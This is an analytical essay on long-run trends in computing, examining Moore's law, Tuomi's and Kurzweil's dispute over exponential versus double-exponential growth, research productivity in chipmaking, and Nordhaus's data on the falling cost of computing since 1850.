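Tuomi tested the law on Intel's own figures. The company's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling the first number for 29 years, every 18 months and then every two years, gives

$$2{,}250 \times 2^{29/1.5} \approx 1.49 \text{ billion} \qquad\qquad 2{,}250 \times 2^{29/2} \approx 52 \text{ million}$$

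The 18-month version gives a count 35 times the real one, or about 1.4 billion transistors too many. The two-year version gives a count about 10 million too high, or 24 percent, which amounts to seven or eight months of growth. Tuomi concludes that Moore's law "never was valid". That is fair to the 18-month version but much too harsh on Moore's own 1975 forecast, since the doubling time between these two chips was 24.5 months.

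Transistor counts grew unevenly. Tuomi fitted trends to the whole range of Intel processors and found that counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Growth then sped up, with the count rising from 7.5 million in the Pentium II in 1997 to 42 million in the Pentium 4 in 2000, a doubling every 14 or 15 months. Much of this increase came from moving cache memory, a small fast store that had been on separate chips, onto the processor itself. In 1998 this change took the Celeron, Intel's budget processor, from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months.

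Kurzweil replied that doubling at irregular intervals is still exponential growth. He is right over the full 29 years, because the slow stretches and the late surge nearly cancel out. But exponential growth is not enough to support his own model of progress, which is double exponential and so requires doubling times to shrink. Intel's doubling times had no lasting decline. Measured from 1959, the doubling time rose from about one year to about two.

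Kurzweil also objected that low-end chips distort Tuomi's plot. This is a good objection if the plot tests Moore's 1975 claim, which concerned the most complex chips, but not if it tests a claim about the computing power that people typically buy, because low-end chips then belong in the data.

His third point was arithmetical. Tuomi had taken a price fall of 32 percent a year to mean that prices halve in 30 months, and Kurzweil put the correct figure at under 22. Kurzweil is right. A price that falls by 32 percent leaves 68 percent, and 0.68 multiplied by itself reaches one half after 1.8 years, or 21.6 months. Thirty months is how long a quantity takes to double if it *grows* by 32 percent a year. The same slip runs through the halving times in Tuomi's 2002 paper, which come from studies of personal computer prices corrected for improvements in quality:

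| Period | Price fall per year | Tuomi's halving time | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18 percent | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34 percent | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41 percent | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, another method | 17 percent | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction changes one of Tuomi's conclusions. He denied that the cost of computing had ever halved every 18 months, but on the fastest estimate it fell even faster than that in the late 1990s. In the 1980s, when people were already quoting 18 months, it fell less than half as fast. The last two rows of the table cover nearly the same years but differ almost threefold, so the method of adjusting prices matters more than Tuomi's mistake. In *The Pessimist*, the economist Kling concluded from Tuomi's paper that the doubling time is perhaps three years, whichever version of the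 law one uses. That is reasonable for some of the older price data, but a year too long for transistor counts.

### Density and cost to 2026

Transistor counts have kept doubling about every two years for another quarter of a century, if "chip" is defined generously. The Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors in 2000, and thirteen doublings would bring that to 344 billion in 2026. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI processors, lists 336 billion for its 2026 processor, Rubin.

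Rubin, however, is a package with two main dies, the separate pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. The machines that print circuits can cover only about 850 square millimetres at a time, and Nvidia's largest dies have been close to that limit since 2017. Its biggest die that year held 21 billion transistors. Rubin's hold at most 168 billion each, eight times as many after nine years, so density on these leading chips has doubled no faster than about every three years. Another company, Cerebras, reached 4 trillion transistors in 2024 by making a single chip from a whole silicon wafer. A chart of "the most complex chip" can therefore stay on Moore's line, or rise well above it, while transistors shrink more slowly.

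Growth in memory capacity slowed earlier. DRAM capacity per chip had quadrupled every three years, but from 1998 it doubled only every two years, and according to the passage MIRI quotes, it doubled just once between 2006 and 2010. The memory cells used for cache on processors have also nearly stopped shrinking. They are the same size in the main 3-nanometre process of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, as in the 5-nanometre process that preceded it.

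The trend in the cost of a transistor, Moore's subject in 1965, has probably changed most. At an industry conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented estimates that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, around 2012. Chipmakers have disputed such figures, and Intel said in 2017 that its own costs were still falling. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but press reports put a finished wafer at about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre process and $30,000 for the 2-nanometre process, which entered mass production in late 2025. TSMC expects the newer process to fit about 15 percent more transistors into the same area. If the reported prices are right, each transistor costs about 30 percent more than in the previous generation, at least until the process matures.

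Price-performance, the computation per second that a fixed sum buys, can still improve while transistor costs stay flat. Designers can get more computation out of each transistor by specializing a chip for one kind of work or by calculating with less precise numbers. But those gains have different causes from the shrinking of transistors that drove the older trend, so we can't infer much from that trend about how long they will last.

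### Why the pace held

Moore's law is not a law of nature, and the trend could continue only if several conditions held, including demand for more complex chips. In the mid-1960s the industry could make chips more complex than it knew how to sell. Each complex chip tended to suit only one customer's machine, and Moore later recalled having to design and test hundreds of types that sold perhaps 10 to 100 units each. Calculators and memory chips solved this problem because they sold in large volumes and were fairly easy to design. The microprocessor then let one design serve many purposes, with customers writing the software. Tuomi says the personal computer in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s also created the demand the industry needed. He writes that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter", and chipmakers delayed that end by finding new markets.

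Competition held firms to the schedule, because a firm lost customers if it moved too slowly or delayed its product to attempt a bigger leap. Mollick gives the example of the 64-kilobit DRAM around 1980. American manufacturers tried to introduce new techniques early, ran into trouble, and came to market almost two years after their Japanese rivals. In earlier years the whole generation of chips would have arrived late. But the Japanese government and five electronics companies had spent the late 1970s on a joint research programme, and those companies met the expected date by improving existing designs. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

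From the 1990s, industry roadmaps set out years ahead the expected pace of progress and what each generation of chips would require, so that suppliers of equipment and materials could aim for the same date as the chipmakers. Progress was regular partly because people believed in Moore's law and planned around it. But Tuomi found that the 2001 roadmap was inconsistent about the pace, defining Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months while assuming a doubling every three years in its near-term microprocessor forecasts.

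Keeping to the schedule became steadily more expensive. Before Intel gave up DRAM in the mid-1980s, it estimated that staying in the business would take $400 million in new facilities. By 2002 a new chip factory cost $2 billion.

### More researchers for every doubling

Research costs rose too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They start from an accounting identity:

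$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a constant 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. It estimates the effective number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the wage of highly educated workers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate is held constant, research productivity, meaning growth per researcher, must have fallen by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the larger workforce would have doubled transistor counts about every 40 days.

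The size of the decline depends on whose spending counts. The 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues gives a range from 8-fold, with a narrow definition of relevant research, to 26-fold with a broad one. For Intel and its rival AMD alone, the figure is 352. The science blog Nintil asks whether some companies, such as Intel, have become worse at research while ideas are no harder to find. The figure of 352 is weak evidence for either view. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, so the increase in its spending mostly reflects its growth as a company. The baseline of 18 covers the whole industry and doesn't depend on Intel in this way, but it still can't separate harder problems from worse management or duplicated work, since all of them raise the cost of a doubling.

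The estimate assumes that density has grown steadily at 35 percent a year, which probably makes it conservative. If growth has been slower recently, research productivity has fallen by more than 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues count anything that raises density by a fixed percentage as one idea. Measured instead by the number of transistors added to a chip, each researcher achieves vastly more than in 1971. They acknowledge that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Their unit is the useful one for the singularity hypothesis, because a shrinking doubling time requires a rising percentage growth rate.

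This measure shows no sign that better chips sped up Moore's law. Chip designers have used computers for decades, and each generation of chips gave them better ones. Any help from those machines would have raised research productivity, but productivity fell. The industry kept the growth rate steady by hiring more researchers. An 18-fold increase in research over 21.5 doublings means that each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size and each doubling had become harder by the same amount, those 43 years of progress would have taken about 250 years.

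The same figures are less discouraging if machines do the research. Chalmers's speed explosion, which passes every finite level within four years, assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes 14 percent more work than the one before, while the AI designers still run twice as fast after every doubling, the successive doublings take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years. With the figure for Intel and AMD, the total is still only about 5.8 years. The acceleration would disappear only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the one before, and the increases in the chip data are far smaller than that.

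This calculation shows that the growing research effort needed to find new ideas would not by itself have stopped a speed explosion. It doesn't show that one is likely, because it assumes that chip research needs only faster thinking. Researchers also have to build factories, process wafers and wait for the results of experiments, and none of these would go twice as fast just because the designers thought twice as fast. Making chips denser also speeds them up less than it used to, and clock speeds have risen only a little since the mid-2000s.

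## Kurzweil's century of computing

Moore's law covers one technology and little more than sixty years. Kurzweil found a longer trend by measuring price-performance instead of counting components, which allowed him to compare microprocessors with mechanical calculators. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 well-known machines from across the twentieth century on a semi-log scale, by instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The points curve upward, and Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate of computing was itself growing exponentially. If he is right, the history of computing shows the stronger, relative kind of acceleration, which Moore's law does not.

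### The chart and its sources

The machines span five technologies. The first was the electromechanical calculator, like those used in the 1890 US census, followed by computers built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, so Kurzweil calls it the fifth paradigm. Putting these machines on one scale takes some judgement, since a desk calculator can't run a program and a wartime codebreaking machine never had a market price.

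The roboticist Hans Moravec had already drawn a similar chart. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) covers 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Moravec put the gain at a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Those are ten and twenty doublings, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. It then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to one year in the 1990s, according to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998).

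The two charts agree well, but they share data. Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a version of his chart titled *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*. Its listed sources are online chronologies, magazine articles, histories of computing, and two works by Moravec, including his table of machines. Kurzweil gives the same list for a companion chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, which continues into the present century.

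### Three doubling times and the curves they imply

Kurzweil often sums up the chart in three doubling times. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004) gives the doubling time of price-performance as three years at the beginning of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year at the time of writing. The total rise these figures imply over the century can be compared with the chart.

The simplest curve through them is a doubling time that falls in a straight line, by one year every half-century. With *t* as the number of years since 1900, the number of doublings by 2000 is

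$$\int_0^{100}\frac{dt}{3 - t/50} = 50\ln 3 \approx 55$$

On this line the doubling time reaches zero in 2050, and the curve is a hyperbola with *b* of about 0.03. Taken literally, Kurzweil's three round numbers therefore imply that growth becomes infinite in 2050, although his own model never becomes infinite.

In a double exponential, the doubling time falls by a constant percentage each year instead. If it goes from three years in 1900 to one in 2000, it is 1.7 years in 1950, and the total comes to

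$$\int_0^{100}\frac{3^{\,t/100}}{3}\,dt = \frac{200}{3\ln 3} \approx 61$$

Kurzweil also published the formula that he fitted to the machines. If *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys,

$$S = 10^{\,6.00\,(20.40/6.00)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100}\;-\;11.00}$$

This gives 10<sup>−5</sup> calculations a second in 1900, or about one a day, and 10<sup>9.4</sup> in 2000, or 2.5 billion a second, a rise of 48 doublings.

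| Curve | Doubling time in 1900 | In 1950 | In 2000 | Doublings, 1900–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line decline | 3 years | 2 years | 1 year | 55 |
| Double exponential through the end points | 3 years | 1.7 years | 1 year | 61 |
| Kurzweil's fitted formula | 4.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 48 |

The straight-line decline overstates the century's rise by a factor of about 140, and the double exponential through the end points overstates it by a factor of about 7,000. Both are too high because the round doubling times are averages over long periods. In the 2001 essay, the three-year figure covers 1910 to 1950 and the two-year figure covers 1950 to 1966, and the formula gives 2.8 and 2.0 years for those periods. But the formula's doubling time is more than four years in 1900 and doesn't fall to one year until 2015.

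Forty-eight doublings in a century is an average of one every 2.1 years. A plain exponential with that doubling time would match the formula in 1900 and 2000 but would be 137 times too high in 1950. Mid-century machines fall far below this exponential, which is the evidence that the doubling time was shrinking. They would also fall below it if the growth rate had risen just once, around the Second World War.

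### What the equations assume

Kurzweil explains the curve with his law of accelerating returns. In his account, biological evolution and technology both use the results of one stage to produce the next, so progress speeds up. Better computers, for example, help engineers design still better ones. People also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further.

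The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), puts this into equations. *V* is the power of computing per unit of cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The basic model assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

$$V = c_1W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2V \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_1c_2W$$

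The growth rate is the constant *c*₁*c*₂, so knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. In Kurzweil's own model, therefore, using computers to help design computers is not enough to shorten the doubling time.

To get a double exponential, Kurzweil adds the resources spent on computation, *N*, and assumes that they grow exponentially. The growth of knowledge is now proportional to *N* times *V*:

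$$N = c_3e^{c_4t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2NV = c_1c_2c_3\,e^{c_4t}\,W$$

The growth rate of *W* now rises exponentially along with *N*, and the solution is

$$W = W_0\exp\!\left[\frac{c_1c_2c_3}{c_4}\left(e^{c_4t}-1\right)\right]$$

The model is superexponential only because of its assumption about *N*. If spending levels off, growth becomes exponential again. The 2001 essay gives the same explanation but makes an algebraic error. Its final formula has the form (*C*<sup>t</sup>)<sup>t</sup>, which equals *C* raised to the power *t*², so the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, too slowly for a double exponential.

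The model can be tested because it makes the growth rate of computing power directly proportional to spending, *N*. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century, so *N* should have risen 3.4-fold too, or 1.2 percent a year. That is slower than the world economy grew. Actual spending on computing grew from a small business in tabulators and calculators to about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, according to Kurzweil. If spending rose by far more than 3.4-fold, each dollar must have added less and less to the growth rate, which the model does not account for. The chip data of Bloom and colleagues also suggest diminishing returns, since research effort increased 18-fold while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same.

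Kurzweil also considers stronger feedback. He calls it conservative to assume that computing power is only proportional to knowledge, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. If knowledge, *W*, instead grows at the rate *C*<sup>W</sup>, with *C* greater than 1, it starts slowly and becomes infinite at time 1/ln *C*. If it grows at the rate *W*<sup>a</sup>, it becomes infinite in finite time for any *a* above 1, which is the hyperbolic case of the growth equation with *a* equal to 1 + *b*.

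He sets these variants aside for two reasons. Infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and the trends so far match a double exponential. He then derives the double exponential a second way, from the equation

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W + W\ln W$$

The logarithm represents a network effect. Kurzweil argues that when the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises, but by much less than double. This model needs no separate assumption about spending, but Kurzweil doesn't measure the network effect. If the effect were slightly stronger, with an added term of *W*<sup>1.03</sup>, for example, *W* would again become infinite at a finite date.

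His preference for a finite curve fits his meaning of "singularity". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), he compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, not to a point of infinity. But finite matter and energy also make a long-running double exponential less plausible. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computing would not approach physical limits in this century, but his own formula reaches 10<sup>58</sup> calculations per second for $1,000 in 2100. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second, and the formula passes that number around 2090.

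### When a technology runs out

Kurzweil describes the long-run trend in computing as a series of S-curves. He expects each technology to grow exponentially for a while and then level off, as a logistic curve does. As growth slows, pressure builds for a replacement and research money follows. By then the successor is usually already in use in some niche. In his 2004 statement of the law, Kurzweil writes that around 1960 engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain a vacuum, but transistors already had a strong market in portable radios.

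This is Kurzweil's answer to the main worry about step 2 of the argument from history, that rapid growth tends to level off. The economic part is sensible, since a large industry with a stalled product has every reason to pay for alternatives, and the computing industry can pay more as it grows. But funding a search for alternatives doesn't ensure that any exist.

The historical evidence consists of four transitions between technologies, and not all of them fit the description. Konrad Zuse completed a working relay computer in Germany in 1941, and ENIAC, an American computer with some 18,000 vacuum tubes, was running by the end of 1945. Computers had hardly begun to use relays when vacuum tubes, which were thousands of times faster, replaced them. Tubes succeeded because they were better, whether or not relays had reached a limit.

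The curve would not necessarily continue even if a successor always arrived. Suppose each technology improves price-performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, before it levels off. If a new one takes over every 20 years, the average doubling time is two years. If the next takes 40 years to arrive, the doubling time becomes four years. For the doubling time to keep shrinking, successors have to arrive at ever shorter intervals or bring ever larger gains, and nothing in the mechanism ensures either.

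Kurzweil's forecast of the next paradigm is a partial test of his account. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and considered three-dimensional circuits, which could be built from carbon nanotubes, the obvious sixth paradigm. In 2004 he named three-dimensional molecular computing as the sixth paradigm. In 2026 the leading processors still consist of silicon transistors made on flat wafers, although manufacturers now stack some chips and memory. Price-performance kept rising mainly because designers adapted silicon chips to particular kinds of work.

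The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who publishes updated versions of Kurzweil's chart, counts this as a handover too. In *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), he describes the lead passing from Intel's processors to Nvidia's graphics chips, and then to chips designed specifically for neural networks. This describes the market fairly, but if a new design in the same material counts as a successor, the claim loses most of its value as a forecast, because whatever improves price-performance next will confirm it.

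### Babbage's engine and the IBM 7090

Tuomi, whose check of Moore's law set off the exchange with Kurzweil, attacked the century-long chart in a 2003 paper, and Kurzweil quoted the paper's objections in his reply. Tuomi objected that the chart places the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s, near 1900, although Babbage had died in 1871 and nobody had built it. Nordhaus confirms in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that nobody built either of Babbage's machines in his lifetime. Tuomi also objected that the chart priced the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe from 1959, at $3 million when it cost between $1.6 million and $2 million, and that many of the speeds were theoretical maximums that the machines rarely reached in use.

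Kurzweil replied mainly by pointing to how much computing had grown. MIRI quotes his remark that, if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used "never really existed". The first, at MIT in 1967, ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars. The second, a recent purchase, ran a billion per second and cost $2,000. After inflation, speed per dollar doubled about 25 times in 36 years, or once every 17 months, and Kurzweil's formula gives the same number for those years. This shows that computing grew enormously, which Tuomi hadn't denied, but two machines can't show whether the doubling time was shrinking in between. MIRI thinks the two men were talking past each other, with Tuomi using "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil very loosely.

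The individual errors matter less than they might seem to. At Tuomi's lower price, the 7090's price-performance is 1.9 times the value on the chart, a difference of less than one doubling out of 48. Suppose that 49 machines lie exactly on Kurzweil's fitted curve and that a parabola is fitted to the logarithms of their price-performance. Raising the 7090's price-performance by a factor of 1.9 leaves the average slope almost unchanged and reduces the bend by less than 1 percent.

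Babbage's engine has more influence because it is at one end of the record. If its value on the chart is ten times too high, removing it changes the average slope by only 1 or 2 percent. Removing it also shrinks the bend, by about 6 percent if the machines are spread evenly over the century and by about 12 percent if only six of them date from before 1940. The engine was never built, so it doesn't belong on a chart of real machines, but the curve would still bend without it.

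The complaint about theoretical speeds could be more serious because it affects many points at once. If every machine ran at a third of its stated speed, the whole curve would shift down without changing shape. Its shape would change if the gap between stated and actual speed grew over time. This is plausible because later processors depend on techniques such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished, which help some programs much more than others. If the gap widened tenfold between 1950 and 2000, the century's rise would shrink by about three of its 48 doublings, and the bend would shrink by nearly a quarter. That would weaken the case for superexponential growth, but not for exponential growth.

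### Which machines and which measures

Kurzweil chose the 49 machines for their fame, which is too vague a criterion for someone else to reproduce the list. The choice matters because the machines in Moravec's larger set are widely scattered before the 1990s, when, Moravec suggests, stronger competition drove out poor performers. Picking a few early machines from such a scatter can shift the early end of the curve by more than any of the errors Tuomi found.

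Jurvetson applies a clearer rule and includes only machines at the frontier. He says there are "thousands of invisible dots below the line", including everything Intel had made in the previous 15 years. This rule suits a chart of the best computing that money can buy, but not one of what people typically bought. It also introduces a bias, because the best of thousands of recent chips will outperform the average recent chip by more than the best of a handful of early machines outperformed the average early one. The growing number of products therefore makes the frontier rise somewhat faster than typical computing does. The last point on Jurvetson's chart is a forecast for 2026 of how one company's chip would perform if it were made with a newer process.

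A different list of machines gives a similar overall pace. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* reports data from Sandberg and Bostrom in which performance per dollar rises tenfold every 5.6 years, a doubling every 20 months. That growth was slower in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up. The exponential trend doesn't depend on Kurzweil's choice of machines, but the pattern of acceleration changes with the data.

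Critics have also accused Kurzweil of choosing favourable measures. *The Singularity Is Near* has many other charts, covering memory, internet hosts, scientific citations and more, and claims that every aspect of information technology is growing exponentially. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects that he seems to have "cherry-picked his examples" and leaves out technologies that broke his law. The survey for MIRI by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber gives some examples of such technologies. Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004, while the book's chart, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, projected that they would rise until 2016. The cost of SRAM, a fast type of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard drive storage got cheaper for about 30 years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011, and prices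 were comparatively flat for the next few years.

These cases refute the general claim about information technology. The clock speeds also count against the succession argument, since no new technology restored the trend. But the cases don't refute the chart of computing per dollar. Muehlhauser and Rieber compiled their own data on this measure and found that exponential growth had continued to about 2014. However, they couldn't find the sources for a later version of the chart in Kurzweil's 2012 book, or determine whether he had adjusted it for inflation.

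In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that lists of historical milestones may seem to accelerate because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. The milestones would then fall closer together as a list nears the present, whenever its author lives. This selection effect is a serious problem for Kurzweil's broader claims, such as that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more progress than the whole of the nineteenth. It is less of a problem for the computing chart, because the height of each point depends on a machine's measured speed and price, so including more recent machines doesn't raise the curve.

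### The curve since 2000

Kurzweil fitted his formula to twentieth-century data, so later machines are an out-of-sample test. The formula predicts that $1,000 would buy about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2023, the year in which he expected that sum to buy the computing power of a human brain.

In an interview for Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil put the latest figure at 135 billion calculations per second for one dollar. That is 1.35 × 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000, about 80 times less than the formula's value. He described it as a 75-quadrillion-fold increase since 1939, but 135 billion is about 19 quadrillion times his starting value. The larger multiple fits the half a trillion calculations per dollar he gives in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, which is still about 20 times below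 the formula. Inflation since 2000 accounts for less than a factor of two in either gap. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* also puts the shortfall in Kurzweil's own data at two orders of magnitude.

The comparison already favors the formula. Kurzweil stated in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onward assume the calculations used in neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Counting calculations that are 100 times cheaper adds nearly seven doublings without any improvement in hardware.

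A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), argues that Kurzweil's curve has held for 123 years. Its author added a $270 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and judged it on trend. But the post's table gives that card 8 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of the formula's value. A commenter showed that the result depends heavily on the type of calculation. Another card, at $1,600, performs 83 trillion general-purpose operations per second, but 1,321 trillion if one counts the least precise operations and skips many of the zeros. Per $1,000, even that most favourable count is only a thirteenth of the formula's value.

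Recent doubling times don't show the expected decline either. Another commenter, a former chip designer, used a list of the cheapest computing available in different years and found that successive hundredfold gains had taken 6, 9 and 11 years, so the doubling time rose from about 11 months around 2000 to 20 months in the decade before 2023. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) accounted for cloud computing and new types of chip, and found that the cost of computing was still falling rapidly, but more slowly than before the mid-2010s.

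Kurzweil's latest chart no longer shows a double exponential. *The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) plots the best price-performance from 1939 to 2023, which he describes as "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. In the interview he called it "an absolutely straight line". He left out the machines before 1939 to make the rest more comparable, but this also removed Babbage's engine and the other early points that the bend depended on most. If the old formula were right, the doubling time would have fallen from 2.5 years to 11 months over the period of the new chart, and the machines of 1981 would lie a factor of about 150 below a straight line between the chart's endpoints.

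By Kurzweil's figures, price-performance doubled about every 19 months from 1939 to 2023. He also writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, a doubling every 16 months. Growth since 2005 has therefore been slightly faster than before, though part of the gain comes from chips that do less precise calculations. The formula had predicted a roughly 220,000-fold gain.

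Kurzweil still expects the singularity in 2045, but the change from a double exponential to a straight line greatly changes forecasts that far ahead. In the 2005 appendix, he projected that around 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of the human race, which he put at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. If the straight line continues from his 2023 figure with a doubling every 19 months, $1,000 will buy that much computing power around 2084.

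## Nordhaus's cost of computing, 1850 to the present

The upward bend in Kurzweil's original curve could come from steady acceleration or from a single jump in the growth rate. Nordhaus collected better data for distinguishing between the two. His 2007 article, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, puts 253 devices on one scale, from a clerk with a pencil to the personal computers of 2006.

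### One scale for clerks and computers

Nordhaus set the speed of hand calculation to one. A person has one unit of computing power if they can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. For devices from before the Second World War he had little to go on except addition times, since nearly all commercial machines could only add. To compare these with later computers he used a formula of Moravec's:

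$$\text{power} = \frac{6 + \log_2(\text{memory}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{word length})}{\tfrac{1}{8}\,(7 \times \text{addition time} + \text{multiplication time})}$$

The denominator is the average time per operation, in seconds, if seven operations in eight are additions. The numerator is a rough measure of the information each operation produces. Memory and word length (the size of the numbers a machine handles) are both in bits. A clerk handles five-digit numbers, which are about 16.6 bits long, and Nordhaus allows one decimal digit of memory, or 3.3 bits. The numerator is then 16.0 and the denominator 16.1, so the clerk's power is almost exactly one.

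For computers from the mid-1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus also used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. It includes the time a machine spends reading data and printing results. According to *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an early draft of the article, Knight based the formula on real work, namely 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs. For later machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs run on many computers. The SPEC benchmark, for example, includes programs that play chess and simulate a car crash. Nordhaus linked each scale to the next using machines that had scores on both.

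The cost of a computation includes the cost of the machine and the cost of running it. Nordhaus sets a machine's yearly cost at 10 percent of its price for interest plus 10 percent for wear, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. He adds operating costs, including the operator's wages. Because wages are included, he can also calculate a cost for hand calculation, which has no machine cost.

To check the chain of measures, a colleague of Nordhaus's timed a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula converted these times into 470 billion units, compared with 410 billion from the chain of later measures. The agreement shows that the scale changed little as Nordhaus moved from one measure to the next. It doesn't show that arithmetic is a good measure of what computers do, because both figures depend on the same formula for hand calculation.

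### Where the chain is weakest

The punched-card tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the 1890 US census shows why early machines are hard to rate. It could only count how many cards had a hole in a given place. In a government test, it processed about one card every two seconds. To apply Moravec's formula, Nordhaus treated each card as a single 288-bit number, because a card had 288 places for holes, and assumed that the machine multiplied by repeated addition. These assumptions give the tabulator a score about ten times that of hand calculation, which underrates it for counting a census but overrates it for any other work.

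Scores for similar machines also disagree. In the 2002 draft, an IBM tabulator from 1919 is rated at less than an eighth of the power of Hollerith's tabulator, which a forerunner of IBM had made nearly thirty years earlier. Nordhaus had recalculated the older machine's score from its recorded speed but took the newer one's from Moravec. Some prices are also uncertain. For EDSAC, a computer finished at Cambridge in 1949, historical sources put the cost between £2,500 and a million dollars, and Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000. The 2007 article covers 32 technologies from before 1940, and Nordhaus considers the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them.

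The data have a less obvious weakness around 1980, where Nordhaus switches from formulas to benchmarks. The benchmarks rate machines relative to the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer from the late 1970s, which has a rating of one. In the 2002 draft its entry is 6.4, because Nordhaus computed it with the older formulas. If the formulas overrated other 1970s machines by as much, progress from the 1970s to the 1980s would look too slow by a factor of 6.4, or about 18 percentage points a year for a decade. Nordhaus found an unusually slow decade at this point and couldn't explain it. It is unclear whether the 2007 data still contain the mismatch, but it could account for most of the slowdown.

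The measured rate of improvement also depends on the benchmark. Nordhaus compared two tests of office software on the same 30 computers from 1998 and 1999. Performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on one test and 24 percent on the other.

### The break around 1944

Computing speed rose about 2 trillion-fold from hand calculation to 2006. The amount of computing a dollar could buy, adjusted for inflation, rose 7 trillion-fold, and the amount an hour's wages could buy rose 73 trillion-fold. The wage figure is higher because real wages rose about tenfold. The article's abstract gives a slightly wider range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

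Almost all of this improvement came after the Second World War. Before the war, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk. In 1946 the US Army's most expert operator of the electric calculator in Japan competed against a champion abacus user from the Japanese postal ministry. The abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, compared with 120 seconds for the calculator operator, and won four of the five contests.

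Nordhaus estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each decade after 1945. He gives logarithmic rates, which are larger than ordinary percentages when costs fall quickly. A logarithmic rate of 45 percent means the cost falls 36 percent a year.

| Period | Logarithmic rate of decline (percent a year) | Ordinary fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 0.6 percent | More than a century |
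| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 36 percent | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 35 percent | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 30 percent | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 19 percent | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 52 percent | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 46 percent | 14 months |

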